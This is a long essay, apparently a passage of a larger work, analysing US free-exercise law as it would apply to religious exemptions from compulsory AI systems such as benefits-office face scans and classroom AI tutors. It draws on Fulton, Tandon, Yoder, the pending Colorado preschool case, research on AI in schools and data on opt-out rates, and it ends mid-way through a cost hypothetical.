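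Devjani Mishra, a lawyer who represents employers, says in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) that her clients are already getting requests to avoid AI, some of them couched in religious terms. The religious wording is a reason to look closely at the requests, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty, because a sincere believer would use it too.

Officials may ask whether a person really holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true. Durman could point to three decades of humanism and to the AI features he had switched off on his own devices. A claimant who spends her evenings chatting with an AI companion would struggle to convince officials that her faith forbids her to talk to a chatbot at the benefits office.

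Inconsistency is poor proof of insincerity. An Amish man who keeps a cell phone against his church's rules may still believe in those rules, since many believers fall short of what they believe. A recent convert may have no record of religious practice at all. If officials demand perfect consistency, they will reject honest people and accept applicants who have prepared a good story.

The number of false claims will depend largely on what a person gains by making one. If callers to an agency's phone line can reach an employee immediately by saying "my religion forbids me to talk to a machine," many will soon say it falsely, unless those who say it have to wait longer than everyone else.

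For a simple identity check, an individual test is better. If the office believes a liar, a clerk spends ten minutes looking at a passport, but an honest woman turned away because no church shares her belief may be unable to pay her rent.

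## Is a mandate still general when an agency already makes exceptions?

An agency that requires an AI system tends to need a manual route as well, because face-matching software can fail on a badly scarred face or confuse twins, phones break, and a chatbot is little use to someone whose language it handles badly. A religious objector can ask why that route is closed to her when a clerk who could check her passport may already be checking other people's. She doesn't need *Yoder* to make this argument. Under *Smith*, a law that burdens religious practice must pass strict scrutiny unless it is neutral and generally applicable, and some kinds of exception stop a law from being generally applicable.

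An objector still has to show a burden first, so the argument from existing exceptions is most useful against face scans, chatbots and tutors, which require her to do something.

### A power that nobody had used

In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Philadelphia's decision to stop referring foster children to Catholic Social Services because the agency would not work with same-sex couples. The agency's contract forbade it to reject people for their sexual orientation unless a city commissioner granted an exception in the commissioner's "sole discretion". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021), the city had never granted an exception and argued that the clause didn't cover the service in dispute.

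All nine justices ruled for the agency. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that "the creation of a formal mechanism for granting exceptions" by itself made the policy not generally applicable, because it invited officials to decide which reasons deserved sympathy. Philadelphia therefore needed a compelling reason to refuse this particular agency an exception, and its general interest in equal treatment was not enough.

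The idea came from *Smith*, where Justice Scalia had to explain why Adell Sherbert won her unemployment benefits. Officials in such programs decide case by case whether a claimant had "good cause" to turn down work. If they accept other personal reasons, Scalia wrote, they need a compelling reason to reject religious hardship. *Individualized Exemptions, Vaccine Mandates, and the New Free Exercise Clause* (Rothschild 2022) argues that *Fulton* stretched this principle a long way, because officials had judged the reasons of claimants like Sherbert, but Philadelphia had not judged anyone's. The law professors Douglas Laycock and Thomas Berg think the contract clearly fell within the old principle. Rothschild seems right about the size of the change, but lower courts have to apply *Fulton* either way.

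### Hair salons and prayer meetings

The other test concerns what a rule allows people to do, whether or not any official has discretion. During the pandemic, California limited gatherings in private homes, including those for worship, to three households. More households could gather in hair salons, shops, movie theaters and indoor restaurants. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), five Supreme Court justices blocked the limit on religious gatherings while the case continued.

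The Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in Tandon v. Newsom (2021) held that a rule is not generally applicable if it treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise". Courts judge whether two activities are comparable by the risks they pose to the interest the government says it is protecting, not by "the reasons why people gather". If the government lets other activities go ahead with precautions, it must show that the religious one would be more dangerous even with the same precautions.

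Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, thought the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings at home, which California had also limited to three households. The state's experts had testified, without contradiction, that people at home talk for longer, in smaller and less ventilated rooms, and are less likely to wear masks. Kagan's argument about the evidence was stronger than the majority's. Even under the majority's rule, an agency should still be able to defend its policy if it can prove that religious exceptions are riskier than those it already allows.

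The justices have not explained how the two tests fit together. SCOTUSblog noted that the majority in *Fulton* did not mention *Tandon*. The Congressional Research Service suggested that comparability may matter when a rule favors specified secular activities, but not when officials can grant exceptions at their discretion.

### A waiver "for good cause"

Suppose a state unemployment office requires a face match but lets a supervisor waive it "for good cause" and allow the claimant to show a passport at the counter instead. Over a year, the supervisor waives it for a man with burns, a woman whose phone camera is broken, and a man whose twin brother keeps triggering a fraud alert. Another claimant says her religion forbids her to let a machine read her face, but the supervisor replies that this isn't good cause.

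Her case closely resembles Sherbert's, including the wording of the rule. Under *Fulton*, the office would face strict scrutiny even if the supervisor had never waived the match for anyone. It would have to explain why it can't make the same exception for her as it did for the twin, and it would struggle to do so because a clerk can check her passport just as reliably.

An agency can also create discretion by accident. In August 2021, Western Michigan University told its athletes by text message that they needed a COVID-19 vaccine to stay fully involved in sports, and that it would consider medical and religious exemptions "on an individual basis". The university later said it had meant only that objectors could keep their scholarships. It let no unvaccinated athlete play, even for medical reasons. The Sixth Circuit relied on the policy's wording and ruled for the athletes, as Rothschild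 recounts. An unemployment office could make the same mistake with one sentence on its website, such as "If you have trouble with the face check, call us and we'll look at your situation."

Strict scrutiny doesn't guarantee that the objector wins. Laycock argued that governments could still easily justify refusing religious exemptions from vaccination against infectious disease. Rothschild thinks this overlooks that once a judge has found that officials can make exceptions for other reasons, it is hard for those officials to argue that they can't allow one for religion. Rothschild's argument is more convincing for an identity check than for a pandemic, because having a clerk check identity at the counter is a tested alternative to the AI system.

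### A list of medical grounds

Suppose the office's lawyers delete the waiver. The new rule excuses a claimant only if a doctor certifies that an injury, blindness or a tremor prevents her from completing the scan. The supervisor checks only that the certificate is real. The woman with the broken phone has to borrow one, and the twin has to keep appealing.

The office is now much less likely to lose under *Fulton*. Maine required health care workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 but excused anyone whose own medical provider certified that they should not have the vaccine. In *Does 1-6 v. Mills*, the First Circuit held that this was a "single objective exemption" and not a system of individual ones. The state had decided in advance which reason counted, and private clinicians decided who qualified. The Supreme Court denied the workers emergency relief. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito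 dissented, reasoning that *Fulton* covered Maine's rule because individual exemptions were available.

*Tandon* is a bigger problem for the office, and the vaccine cases help less than they seem to. The medical exemption that the Second Circuit accepted in *Miller* served the same goal as the vaccine rule, but a medical exemption from a face scan does nothing to prevent fraud. Excusing the man with burns creates the same fraud risk as excusing the religious objector, because both hand a passport to the same clerk. If courts compare risks and ignore reasons, it doesn't matter that he is unable to take the scan while she refuses it for religious reasons.

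The office could reply that more people would use a religious exception than the medical one. New York legislators heard in 2019 that religious exemptions from vaccination outnumbered medical ones by five to one. At six schools in Rockland County, the center of the measles outbreak, up to 20% of pupils had religious exemptions. If a few dozen people a year bring a doctor's certificate but thousands would claim a religious objection, the clerks might have to rush their checks and miss forged passports. An impostor may also find it easier to profess a belief than to get a certificate. These are good arguments if the office has evidence for them, but *Tandon* gives little guidance on whether the number of people who would use an exception matters.

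A school could defend a medical exception to an AI tutor more easily than some other exceptions. If it excuses a boy with epilepsy because the animations give him seizures, the exception serves the school's aim of teaching him, just as a medical exemption from a vaccine mandate serves health. An exception for pupils without internet at home would be harder to distinguish from a religious one, since both groups would miss the same lessons.

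### Catholic preschools in Colorado

The Supreme Court is now considering how much exceptions matter. In *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, the Archdiocese of Denver, two parishes and two parents are challenging Colorado's universal preschool program. (Lisa Roy runs the state's early childhood department, and the case is unrelated to *Bowen v. Roy*.) The program pays for up to 15 hours of preschool a week at public and private schools. Participating schools must give families an equal opportunity to enroll regardless of religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, income or disability. The Catholic preschools admit only families who support Catholic beliefs, including those on sex and gender, so Colorado excludes them from the program.

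The archdiocese says Colorado already makes exceptions. According to its petition, quoted in the Supreme Court's *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), the state lets preschools admit only "children of color", "gender-nonconforming children", low-income families or children with disabilities. Colorado told the justices that it allows no exceptions and that these preschools' admissions policies are consistent with its antidiscrimination rules. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the state in September 2025.

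On April 20, 2026, the justices agreed to answer two questions. The first is whether an objector must show "unfettered discretion or categorical exemptions for identical secular conduct" to prove that a rule isn't generally applicable. The second is whether *Carson v. Makin* (2022), in which the Court held that Maine could not exclude religious schools from a tuition program, overrides *Smith* only when government explicitly excludes religious people.

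The Court declined a third question, whether to overrule *Smith*. *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026), from the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, took this as a sign that *Fulton* was as close as the Court would come to doing so. That may be too confident, since Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch said in *Fulton* that they would overrule *Smith*. But for now, a lawyer who wants to avoid *Smith* has to find an exception in the challenged rule or a case like *Carson*.

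At the argument on November 3, Justice Kavanaugh pressed Helen Norton, Colorado's lawyer, about the state's other allowances. He said schools could give priority to children whose parents would be more involved, which "almost inherently discriminates against single-parent families". *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado* (Dunn, 2026), a commentary hostile to the state, also quotes his complaint that Colorado would accept a vegetarian school but not a Catholic one. Kavanaugh thought there was room for everyone, since only 34 of more than 2,000 preschools are Catholic. Norton answered that preschools aren't interchangeable, because a family may need the one that opens early or the one a sibling already attends.

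Justice Jackson told the preschools' lawyer, Nicholas Reaves, that he seemed to want "a special rule for religious schools" (Stanton, *Brett Kavanaugh asks Trump DOJ lawyer if religious exemptions offer "favor"*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor accused the federal government, which supports the preschools, of upending a clear line, and its lawyer replied that "the court currently has a mess" (Whitehurst and Kunzelman, Associated Press, *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion*, 2026).

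CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools* reflects the general expectation, but the Court's docket showed no decision as of December 2, 2026.

### What a ruling could change

If Colorado wins, the unemployment office's medical list would be fairly safe from challenge, because being unable to complete a scan isn't identical to refusing one and the supervisor has no discretion in applying it. The "good cause" waiver would still be vulnerable, because a ruling for Colorado could leave *Fulton* in place.

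If the preschools win on the question about exceptions, the medical list would be at risk too, at least if the justices confirm that conduct can be comparable without being identical. The religious objector could then point to the man with burns. Reaves also argued that Colorado had "flexibly interpreted the mandate" for secular interests while treating it as a hard limit for Catholics. If the Court accepts that argument, informal exceptions might count as well, and an office with a strict written rule could lose because its help desk sends people with broken phones to the counter.

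The question about *Carson* could matter even more in welfare. Chief Justice Roberts said the law in *Carson* had "pretty much the same" effect as Colorado's. If shutting religious people out of a public benefit is enough to trigger strict scrutiny, a claimant who loses her income over a face scan could demand it even if the office makes no exceptions. That reasoning wouldn't help a pedestrian filmed by a police camera. The justices could also easily avoid going that far by limiting the ruling to schools.

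The National Association of Counties warned that even a modest loosening of the standard would invite challenges to zoning, employment, tax and public health rules. Compulsory AI systems would presumably face challenges too, since many of them need a manual backup.

### The safety of a rigid rule

These tests give agencies an incentive to refuse all exceptions. An office that lets supervisors help anyone in difficulty is easy to sue, while an office that requires everybody to complete a scan before being paid can rely on *Smith*. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Alito suggested in *Fulton* that a government might escape strict scrutiny by eliminating its exemptions. A cautious lawyer might tell the unemployment office to do that. The man with burns and the woman with the broken phone would then lose their payments because of a lawsuit that didn't involve them.

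Religious objectors dislike the incentive too. In Becket's *St Mary Reply Brief*, the preschools' lawyers complain that governments can make a rule count as generally applicable "merely by careful drafting or creative interpretation". They have a point, because the rule puts the same pressure on a believer's conscience whether or not the office excuses someone else.

Defenders of *Tandon* can reply that an agency doesn't have to choose between harshly refusing every exception and facing lawsuits, because only exceptions with comparable risks count. The office could excuse a claimant whose identity another agency had confirmed in person last week, and a religious objector with no such confirmation couldn't use that exception to claim one of their own. If an exception carries the same risk, the office can extend it to religious objectors, since it already has a counter and a clerk to serve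 them.

This is a good answer to the problem under *Tandon*, but not to the one under *Fulton*, where discretion alone can trigger strict scrutiny. The office can't abolish discretion either, because federal disability law requires public agencies to make reasonable changes for disabled people, and somebody has to judge what is reasonable. Rothschild sees a similar problem for government employers, who have to consider disabled workers' needs individually and may thereby expose themselves to religious claims.

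The simplest solution is to keep the waiver and state that a religious objection is good cause. The office should still be careful in checking sincerity. Cleveland's municipal court offered its staff religious exemptions from a vaccine mandate, but rejected two employees' requests because it considered their objections secular. A federal judge in Ohio held that the exemption process made the mandate not generally applicable. That decision goes too far, because it would make it risky for an agency that offers religious exemptions to ask any questions about a request. But an office could avoid the dispute by accepting a signed statement, as the IRS does.

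## What an exemption from classroom AI would do to children

A father who signs a statement of religious objection to keep his eight-year-old daughter away from an AI tutor is deciding for her, unlike a claimant who signs one to avoid a face scan herself. If he is wrong about what his daughter needs, she may not find out until she has grown up. Wisconsin raised a similar worry about Amish children, and Justice Douglas took it more seriously than anyone else on the Court.

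### The one child who testified

Frieda Yoder was the only one of the three children to testify. On cross-examination she agreed that her religion was the only reason she had stopped going to school, so Douglas voted with the majority in her father's case. He dissented in the cases of Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy because nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy the same question, and he wanted new hearings where they could answer it.

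Douglas reasoned that a court that excuses parents on religious grounds imposes the parents' idea of religious duty on their children. If a child is mature enough to disagree, the court should hear from her first, and if she wants to go to high school, the state may well be able to override her parents. He wrote that an Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with tradition to do it. He thought 14 was old enough to be heard because judges in custody cases listen to much younger children, and he cited psychologists such as Jean Piaget for the view that a 14-year-old's moral judgment is close to an adult's.

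Chief Justice Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so the case concerned their rights, not their children's. Wisconsin had never claimed that anyone was keeping a child home against the child's wishes. Burger left open how to decide a case in which a state did claim this, but warned that such a case would raise grave questions about religious freedom. He added that parents who choose a church school do not generally consult their teenagers either, so Wisconsin's argument would threaten those schools too.

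That is a fair account of how Wisconsin had argued its case, but it doesn't answer Douglas. A ruling for Wallace Miller had the same effect on Barbara's schooling whether or not she was a party. Still, Douglas put too much weight on Frieda's answer. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) quotes the law professor Emily Buss, who points out that Frieda answered leading questions in open court in front of her family's minister. Few 15-year-olds would have contradicted their parents in that setting.

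A school could do better by privately asking an older pupil what she wants before excusing her from AI, though asking a six-year-old would tell it very little. The older pupil might want to use the tutor her friends use, or she might object more firmly than her parents do, as the Texas sophomore who refused a badge with a radio chip may have done. The effort should depend on what is at stake. Interviewing a girl about one AI exercise a week would be excessive, but it would be sensible if her parents wanted to take her out of most of her mathematics lessons until she was 18.

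If the girl disagreed with her parents, the school would be in a difficult position, because *Mahmoud* protects the parents' right to direct her religious upbringing. Burger's opinion does not rule out the state taking her side, but it does not establish that the state would win.

### How open a child's future should be

Douglas's argument covers only children old enough to have a view. The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a broader one in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. The child can't use these rights yet, but adults can violate them in advance by closing off choices she would have had as an adult. A six-year-old can't choose a career, for example, but if nobody ever teaches her to read, other people have made much of that choice for her.

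Feinberg thought an education that prepares a child for only one way of life wrongs her. But in the case of the Amish, he saw so little difference between eight years of basic schooling and ten that he thought the result in *Yoder* could plausibly be defended.

Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro disagreed with that result in *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996). They saw parents as being like trustees, who must use their authority for the child's benefit and not to keep a church alive. They thought children need to learn to reason critically about how they were raised, and that the Amish took their children out of school at the age when high school might have helped them learn this. They also thought a democracy needs citizens who can reason critically.

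William Galston, who defends *Yoder* on the basis of expressive liberty, thinks that raising children according to one's deepest beliefs is a central part of that liberty. He thinks a state that made every child question her upbringing would be promoting its own way of life. But he also limits what parents and communities may do by requiring that people have a real chance to leave their community. To have that chance, they must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them, not have been brainwashed, and be able to take part in at least one of them.

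Galston and Feinberg start from different premises, but both want a child to be able to live outside the community that raised her. Arneson and Shapiro are more demanding, because they also want her to practice questioning the life she has. Parents who decline an AI tutor could satisfy Feinberg and Galston fairly easily if their daughter learned the same mathematics on paper.

It is less clear whether parents who refuse classroom AI could satisfy Arneson and Shapiro. A girl from a strict family might benefit from asking a chatbot things she would never dare ask at home. But if she attends a public school, she also has teachers, classmates and a library. An AI tutor may even work against critical thinking if she lets it do her reasoning for her. The argument for an open future counted against Amish parents because more high school almost certainly gave their teenagers more options, but it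 is less obvious that more AI would do the same.

### The right to leave

Rothschild finds a version of this argument in *Yoder*. He argues that the Court accepted Wisconsin's interest in equipping children who might leave the Amish, and disputed only whether they needed two more years of school for it. Justice White's opinion, which Brennan and Stewart joined, relied on the children's having learned to read, write and count. Douglas relied on Frieda's agreement. By Rothschild's count, therefore, four of the seven justices made their votes depend on a child's ability to leave.

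Rothschild's reading of White is convincing, but he probably claims too much with his count. White, Brennan and Stewart also joined Burger's opinion in full, so lower courts will treat that opinion as the Court's. Burger, who was more ambivalent than White, worried that if the state could "save" children from their parents by requiring more school, it would largely determine their religious future. Rothschild himself complains that the majority in *Mahmoud* revived *Yoder*'s protection for parents but ignored its concern for children who might leave.

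Rothschild admits that the two aims conflict. The less a community teaches its children about the outside world, the more likely they are to stay, and the more distinctive the community remains. He thinks no exemption should deprive children of a basic secular education.

Rothschild's main example is the Hasidic community in New York, a group of strictly observant Jews. He argues that the state has long let Hasidic schools deny children, especially boys, a basic secular education, which makes it extremely hard for them to leave the community. He also describes cases in which state courts gave custody to a Hasidic parent over one who had left, and told the parent who had left to follow the religious school's rules at home. Rothschild interviewed people involved and calls his examples extreme, so they can show how an exemption might trap someone but not how often that happens.

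Rothschild's line suggests a condition that a school could attach to an exemption from AI. The school could excuse a girl from the AI tutor as long as she learned the same material another way and took the same tests as her classmates. If she fell well behind, the school could offer her more help from a teacher, and reconsider the exemption only if that failed. Parents who objected only to AI should be able to accept this. Parents who also refused the tests and the teacher's help would be objecting to much more than AI, and White would have found their case "very different".

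### What became of Amish children

Burger assumed that Amish children who left the community could support themselves, since employers would want people with practical skills and good work habits. He had no figures on how many left, but Douglas cited Hostetler's observation that 30% of the members of one Pennsylvania church had left, and others' reports of rates up to 50%.

The sociologist Donald Kraybill wrote in 2001 that more than 90% of Amish children join the church, a figure Rothschild cites. This figure and Hostetler's earlier 30% can't establish that the exemption helped the Amish survive, as Hostetler had predicted it would. The 30% came from a single church, and Hostetler found that losses varied widely between districts. Kraybill was describing a later generation, after Amish life had changed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of *Yoder*, a researcher would need to compare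 similar communities whose children left school at different ages.

A high retention rate is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that young people are content or that they can't see how they would live anywhere else. Kraybill leaned toward the second explanation. Amish teenagers formally choose whether to be baptized, but he thought their upbringing and the people around them steered them toward the church so strongly that they did not have a real choice.

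These figures don't show what the people who left went on to earn or whether they regretted missing high school, the outcomes that matter most to Feinberg's argument. A proper study would follow former Amish for years and compare them with people who resembled them in everything but their schooling. Even a large gap in earnings between former Amish and their neighbors would not show that schooling caused it, because people who leave may also lose their family's help, the community that speaks their first language and any prospect of taking over the farm.

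The alternative that Burger praised has also changed. He described children learning to farm, but some Amish adults now run businesses like Ian Wengerd's metal-fabrication company. An Amish teenager today may need skills that farm training in 1972 didn't include, even if he never leaves the community. In an article that Rothschild cites, Gage Raley argues that *Yoder* should be overturned because the Amish can now use their own private schools or teach their children at home.

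The Amish record is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that an exemption from classroom AI would harm children. It concerns children who missed two years of schooling in a community that could offer them work. A child who skips an AI tutor in a public school misses much less schooling, but she has no family business to join.

### Whether the tutor helps

How much she misses depends on what the tutor would have taught her. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their research review in the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Their collection had grown to 1,686 papers, but they found only 52 that give strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. Five of the new student studies took place in American schools, compared with none in their March review.

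In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article about a research review, Schwartz (2026) noted that almost all the uses of AI came with caveats, even the promising ones. The review found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they have it produce their work, although neither use consistently improves learning. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, American high school students who studied with an interactive AI tool did better than those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. A third study, also in American schools, found no significant overall gain on a delayed test.

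Several of the studies compared an AI tool with the ordinary materials an excused child would use instead, which is the comparison that matters most for an exemption. Some found no immediate benefit over static materials or standard online practice, while others did find gains. A district that called its tutor essential would therefore need evidence comparing that tutor with a decent textbook and a teacher, among children the same age as the excused child.

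The review has large gaps. Most of the student research involved undergraduates, and the new studies measured science and computer science more often than reading or arithmetic, which a third grader would be learning. Most of the papers in the collection had not been peer reviewed. Nobody yet knows whether any gains last for years, and little evidence shows which children benefit most. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Harvard resource drawing on those studies, suggesting caution about averages because AI's effects can depend on a child's age and the skill she is developing.

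A district could easily find an expert with more favorable numbers. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each combined many earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 favored AI, but the auditors found serious flaws in the research that peer reviewers had missed. A judge who wants to know what an exempted child would lose should ask to see the underlying experiments.

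Parents can overstate their case too, for example by citing the Brazilian students in court to argue that chatbots stop children from thinking. Those students used AI to produce their work, which is different from using a tutor that makes a child solve each problem before it gives a hint. For now, a child probably loses nothing by declining a chatbot that writes essays, but might lose a little by declining a good AI tutor. If researchers showed that a particular AI tutor taught struggling readers much better than the available teachers could, declining it would be a serious loss, and the school would have a much stronger reason to refuse an exemption.

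An exemption also wouldn't remove AI from a child's education if her teacher still used it. Walker and colleagues found that AI can save teachers time, but in one new study giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence. Meltzer (2026) reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* that learning a teacher has used AI can affect students' motivation. A girl excused from the tutor might still get a worksheet written by a chatbot. Her parents would have trouble objecting to it on religious grounds, because she wouldn't have had to use the chatbot herself.

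### Reading, arithmetic and chatbots

A district could argue that children need to use AI to learn how to use it, even if an AI tutor taught arithmetic no better than a workbook. Employers and public offices increasingly expect people to deal with AI. The district could therefore count AI among the basic tools that White thought a person needed "to survive in modern society", and argue that an exemption would leave a child unprepared for any life outside her community.

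In one study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, the students who learned the most from an AI tool were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking its answers. A young woman who left a strict community at 20 without those skills could be at a disadvantage in college or in an office job.

But White also asked whether Amish children would be "unable to acquire new academic skills later". A person who can't read at 18 has to catch up on years of work and will struggle with almost everything else in the meantime. Learning to use a chatbot is much easier. Lewis Wengerd, who is Amish, needed only a flip phone to ask ChatGPT about an excavator. Knowing when an answer is wrong is harder, and for that he would rely mostly on what he knew about excavators and a general habit of checking. A child can learn subject knowledge and the habit of checking without a chatbot. The tools also change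 so quickly that an eight-year-old's practice with one may be of little use by the time she looks for a job.

Skill with AI therefore looks more like the two years of schooling the Amish skipped than the eight they accepted. It may be useful, and some children will regret missing it, but most could learn it later. That could change if employers began to expect years of experience with AI, or if schools taught so much through it that pupils without it could not follow other lessons.

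Schools can also teach children about AI without making them use it. A teacher could print out a chatbot's confident but false answer and ask the class to find the mistake. A family whose religion forbids its children to converse with machines might accept that lesson, and it would give a child some of what she would need if she later left the religious community. If the parents wanted her to learn nothing about AI at all, the school would have a better reason to refuse, because Galston's first condition for being able to leave a community is knowing about life outside it.

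Some children would lose more than others. An exemption could harm a boy who has just arrived from Guatemala and follows lessons with translation software, or a blind girl whose software describes pictures to her. Before excusing either child, a school should make sure it has someone who can give the same help, and it may not.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States barred most or all of their pupils from using generative AI for a year. New York City's ban applies through eighth grade, covers nearly 600,000 children, and includes AI tutors as well as chatbots (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). Los Angeles barred all its students, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on district devices (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The district enforces this with software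 that blocks the tools on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

New York's rules are more detailed. Gould (2026) describes them in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, based on a presentation seen shortly before the announcement. High school students could make limited use of AI for subjects such as "AI literacy" and "career readiness". Pupils with disabilities and those learning English could keep their assistive technology, and there were exceptions for coding and robotics.

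Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). A parent there might not need an exemption until a teacher required students to use it. Families in Lower Merion have less room to refuse, because the school board withdrew its opt-out from devices in June.

The bans would help a religious family that sued a district over its compulsory AI tutor. If strict scrutiny applied, the family's lawyer would ask how requiring the tutor could serve an interest of the highest order when New York and Los Angeles were keeping such tools from almost a million children. Chief Justice Burger in *Yoder* and Justice Gorsuch in the Minnesota septic tank case similarly pointed to more lenient states.

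New York's cutoff is especially awkward for a district that requires AI in elementary school. A pupil who followed the city's policy and left school after eighth grade, as Frieda Yoder did, would never have used a generative AI tool in an ordinary lesson, because the city leaves such use to the years of schooling that the Court let the Amish skip. Those years may still be important for everyone else, but it is hard to call an AI tutor part of an indispensable basic education if the country's largest district postpones it until high school.

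The district would have some good replies. Both bans are temporary, and they followed pressure from parents and teachers as well as doubts about the tools. New York had proposed much looser guidelines in March and dropped them after a backlash. A ban can reflect general caution about chatbots without showing that a well-tested reading tutor doesn't work. Both cities have also reconsidered a ban before. They blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by May New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. If the new bans lapse in 2027, they will be much less useful to the family's lawyer.

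The bans on classroom AI would hardly matter if the court applied rational basis review. They weaken the claim that AI is essential, but the district would not have to make that claim. A school board may reasonably disagree with New York about how to teach fractions, just as states disagree about the age at which children can leave school.

While they last, the bans in New York and Los Angeles mostly remove the need for an exemption. A Muslim father and an atheist mother who both distrust chatbots get the same result, and neither has to explain their beliefs to a principal. But a girl in a New York middle school can't use an AI tutor there even if her parents want her to have one. An opt-out would have let each family choose, although the school would have had to teach some children with AI and others without it.

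## Who bears the cost of opt-outs, and why policing is the hardest case

The exemption in Yoder placed almost no burden on other people. The Amish fathers kept their children at home, and Chief Justice Burger saw no sign of harm to public safety, peace, order or welfare. People who decline AI systems will often burden others, because the state has to serve them some other way. If a school teaches most pupils with AI and a few without it, for example, those few need extra time from the teacher, and the rest of the class may get less. The burden on everyone else depends on how many people decline and who they are.

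### How exemptions spread

Many states that allowed religious exemptions from vaccination assumed only very small religious minorities would use them, according to Dorit Reiss, a law professor quoted in Chalkbeat's *Parents can opt their children out of LGBTQ-friendly storybooks*. Reiss says anti-vaccine Facebook groups now coach nonreligious parents on what to say. Studies have also found that parents who claim a religious exemption often cite safety concerns when questioned.

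In New York's private and parochial schools, the share of pupils with religious exemptions nearly tripled shortly before the 2019 repeal, from 0.54% to 1.53%. In six schools at the center of the measles outbreak, it was as high as 20%. In *Miller*, the Second Circuit noted that city health officials had traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. Of those 44 people, 26 were pupils who also had exemptions.

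Mississippi moved in the other direction in 2023, when a federal judge ordered it to allow religious exemptions. Chalkbeat reports that the state still has high vaccination rates overall but no longer leads the country, and that its rate for children under two is now below the national average. This is weak evidence against the exemption, because children under two aren't in school and vaccination has been falling in many other places.

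Public data systems that let people leave without giving a reason are a better guide to how many would decline AI. Australia gave people until the end of January 2019 to opt out of an electronic health record. About 3% had opted out by early September 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *One in ten Australians opt out of the My Health Record system*. By the deadline, 2,517,921 people had done so, just under 10% of those eligible (iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*). By June 2026, 527,000 people who had opted out or canceled their record had later registered for one, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency (2026).

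In England, patients can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from sharing their confidential records for research and planning. In 2021, a plan to collect records from family doctors pushed the opt-out rate above 5% of the population. More than 1.3 million people opted out that June alone, shortly before an expected deadline. About 60,000 more opted out over four months in 2026, according to *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Palantir, an American company, runs a new NHS data platform, and by the end of September 44,000 people had also filed legal objections to the platform itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*).

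People who opt out don't necessarily oppose the technology. In a May 2026 survey described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 42% of people who said they had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of everyone surveyed. Many respondents were also mistaken about whether they had opted out. About 27% thought they had, but the official rate was 5.62%.

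These figures probably overstate how many people would decline a face scan at a benefits office, because a claimant who declined would have to take a bus to the counter, while an English patient who opts out gets the same treatment from the same doctor. But the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions. Offering recipients a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. An agency that estimates demand by asking the general public could therefore hire too few clerks.

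### Is declining AI like refusing a vaccine?

An unvaccinated child can infect a classmate who never agreed to the risk. Health officials want at least 95% of pupils vaccinated because an outbreak is much less likely above that level. A few more exemptions in one school can therefore weaken everyone's protection. In 2013 and 2014, New York had at least 285 schools where fewer than 85% of pupils were vaccinated.

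Each person who declines a face scan gives a clerk one more passport to check but doesn't make the scan less reliable for the next person, so contagion is a poor model of the harm. It better describes the decision to opt out, which people can copy from a neighbor or a campaign. James Frith, the British health innovation minister, attributed the latest rise in NHS opt-outs to media interest.

Clustering matters for AI too, though the problem here is staffing. An unemployment office could easily handle 300 objectors scattered across a state. If all 300 lived in one small town, perhaps because they belonged to the same church, they could overwhelm the town's only clerk.

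Systems that depend on everyone's records are closer to vaccination. If many patients withhold theirs, researchers learn less about diseases that other people have, and their results may be distorted if those who leave differ in age or health from those who stay. Frith warned MPs that the government's ten-year health plan might not achieve its benefits if patients stopped sharing data. The campaign group medConfidential disagrees in *GPDOO numbers* (2026), noting that England's cancer registry once insisted opt-outs would destroy its dataset, and they haven't. This is reassuring if 5 or 6% of patients opt out, but it doesn't show that the data would still be reliable if 30% did.

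### A hypothetical office with 100,000 claims

Suppose a state unemployment office handles 100,000 claims a year and uses software to match each claimant's face to her driver's license. Anyone may ask for a clerk instead. Keeping a small team of clerks at counters around the state costs the office $400,000 a year, however few people come, plus $20 for each case they handle.

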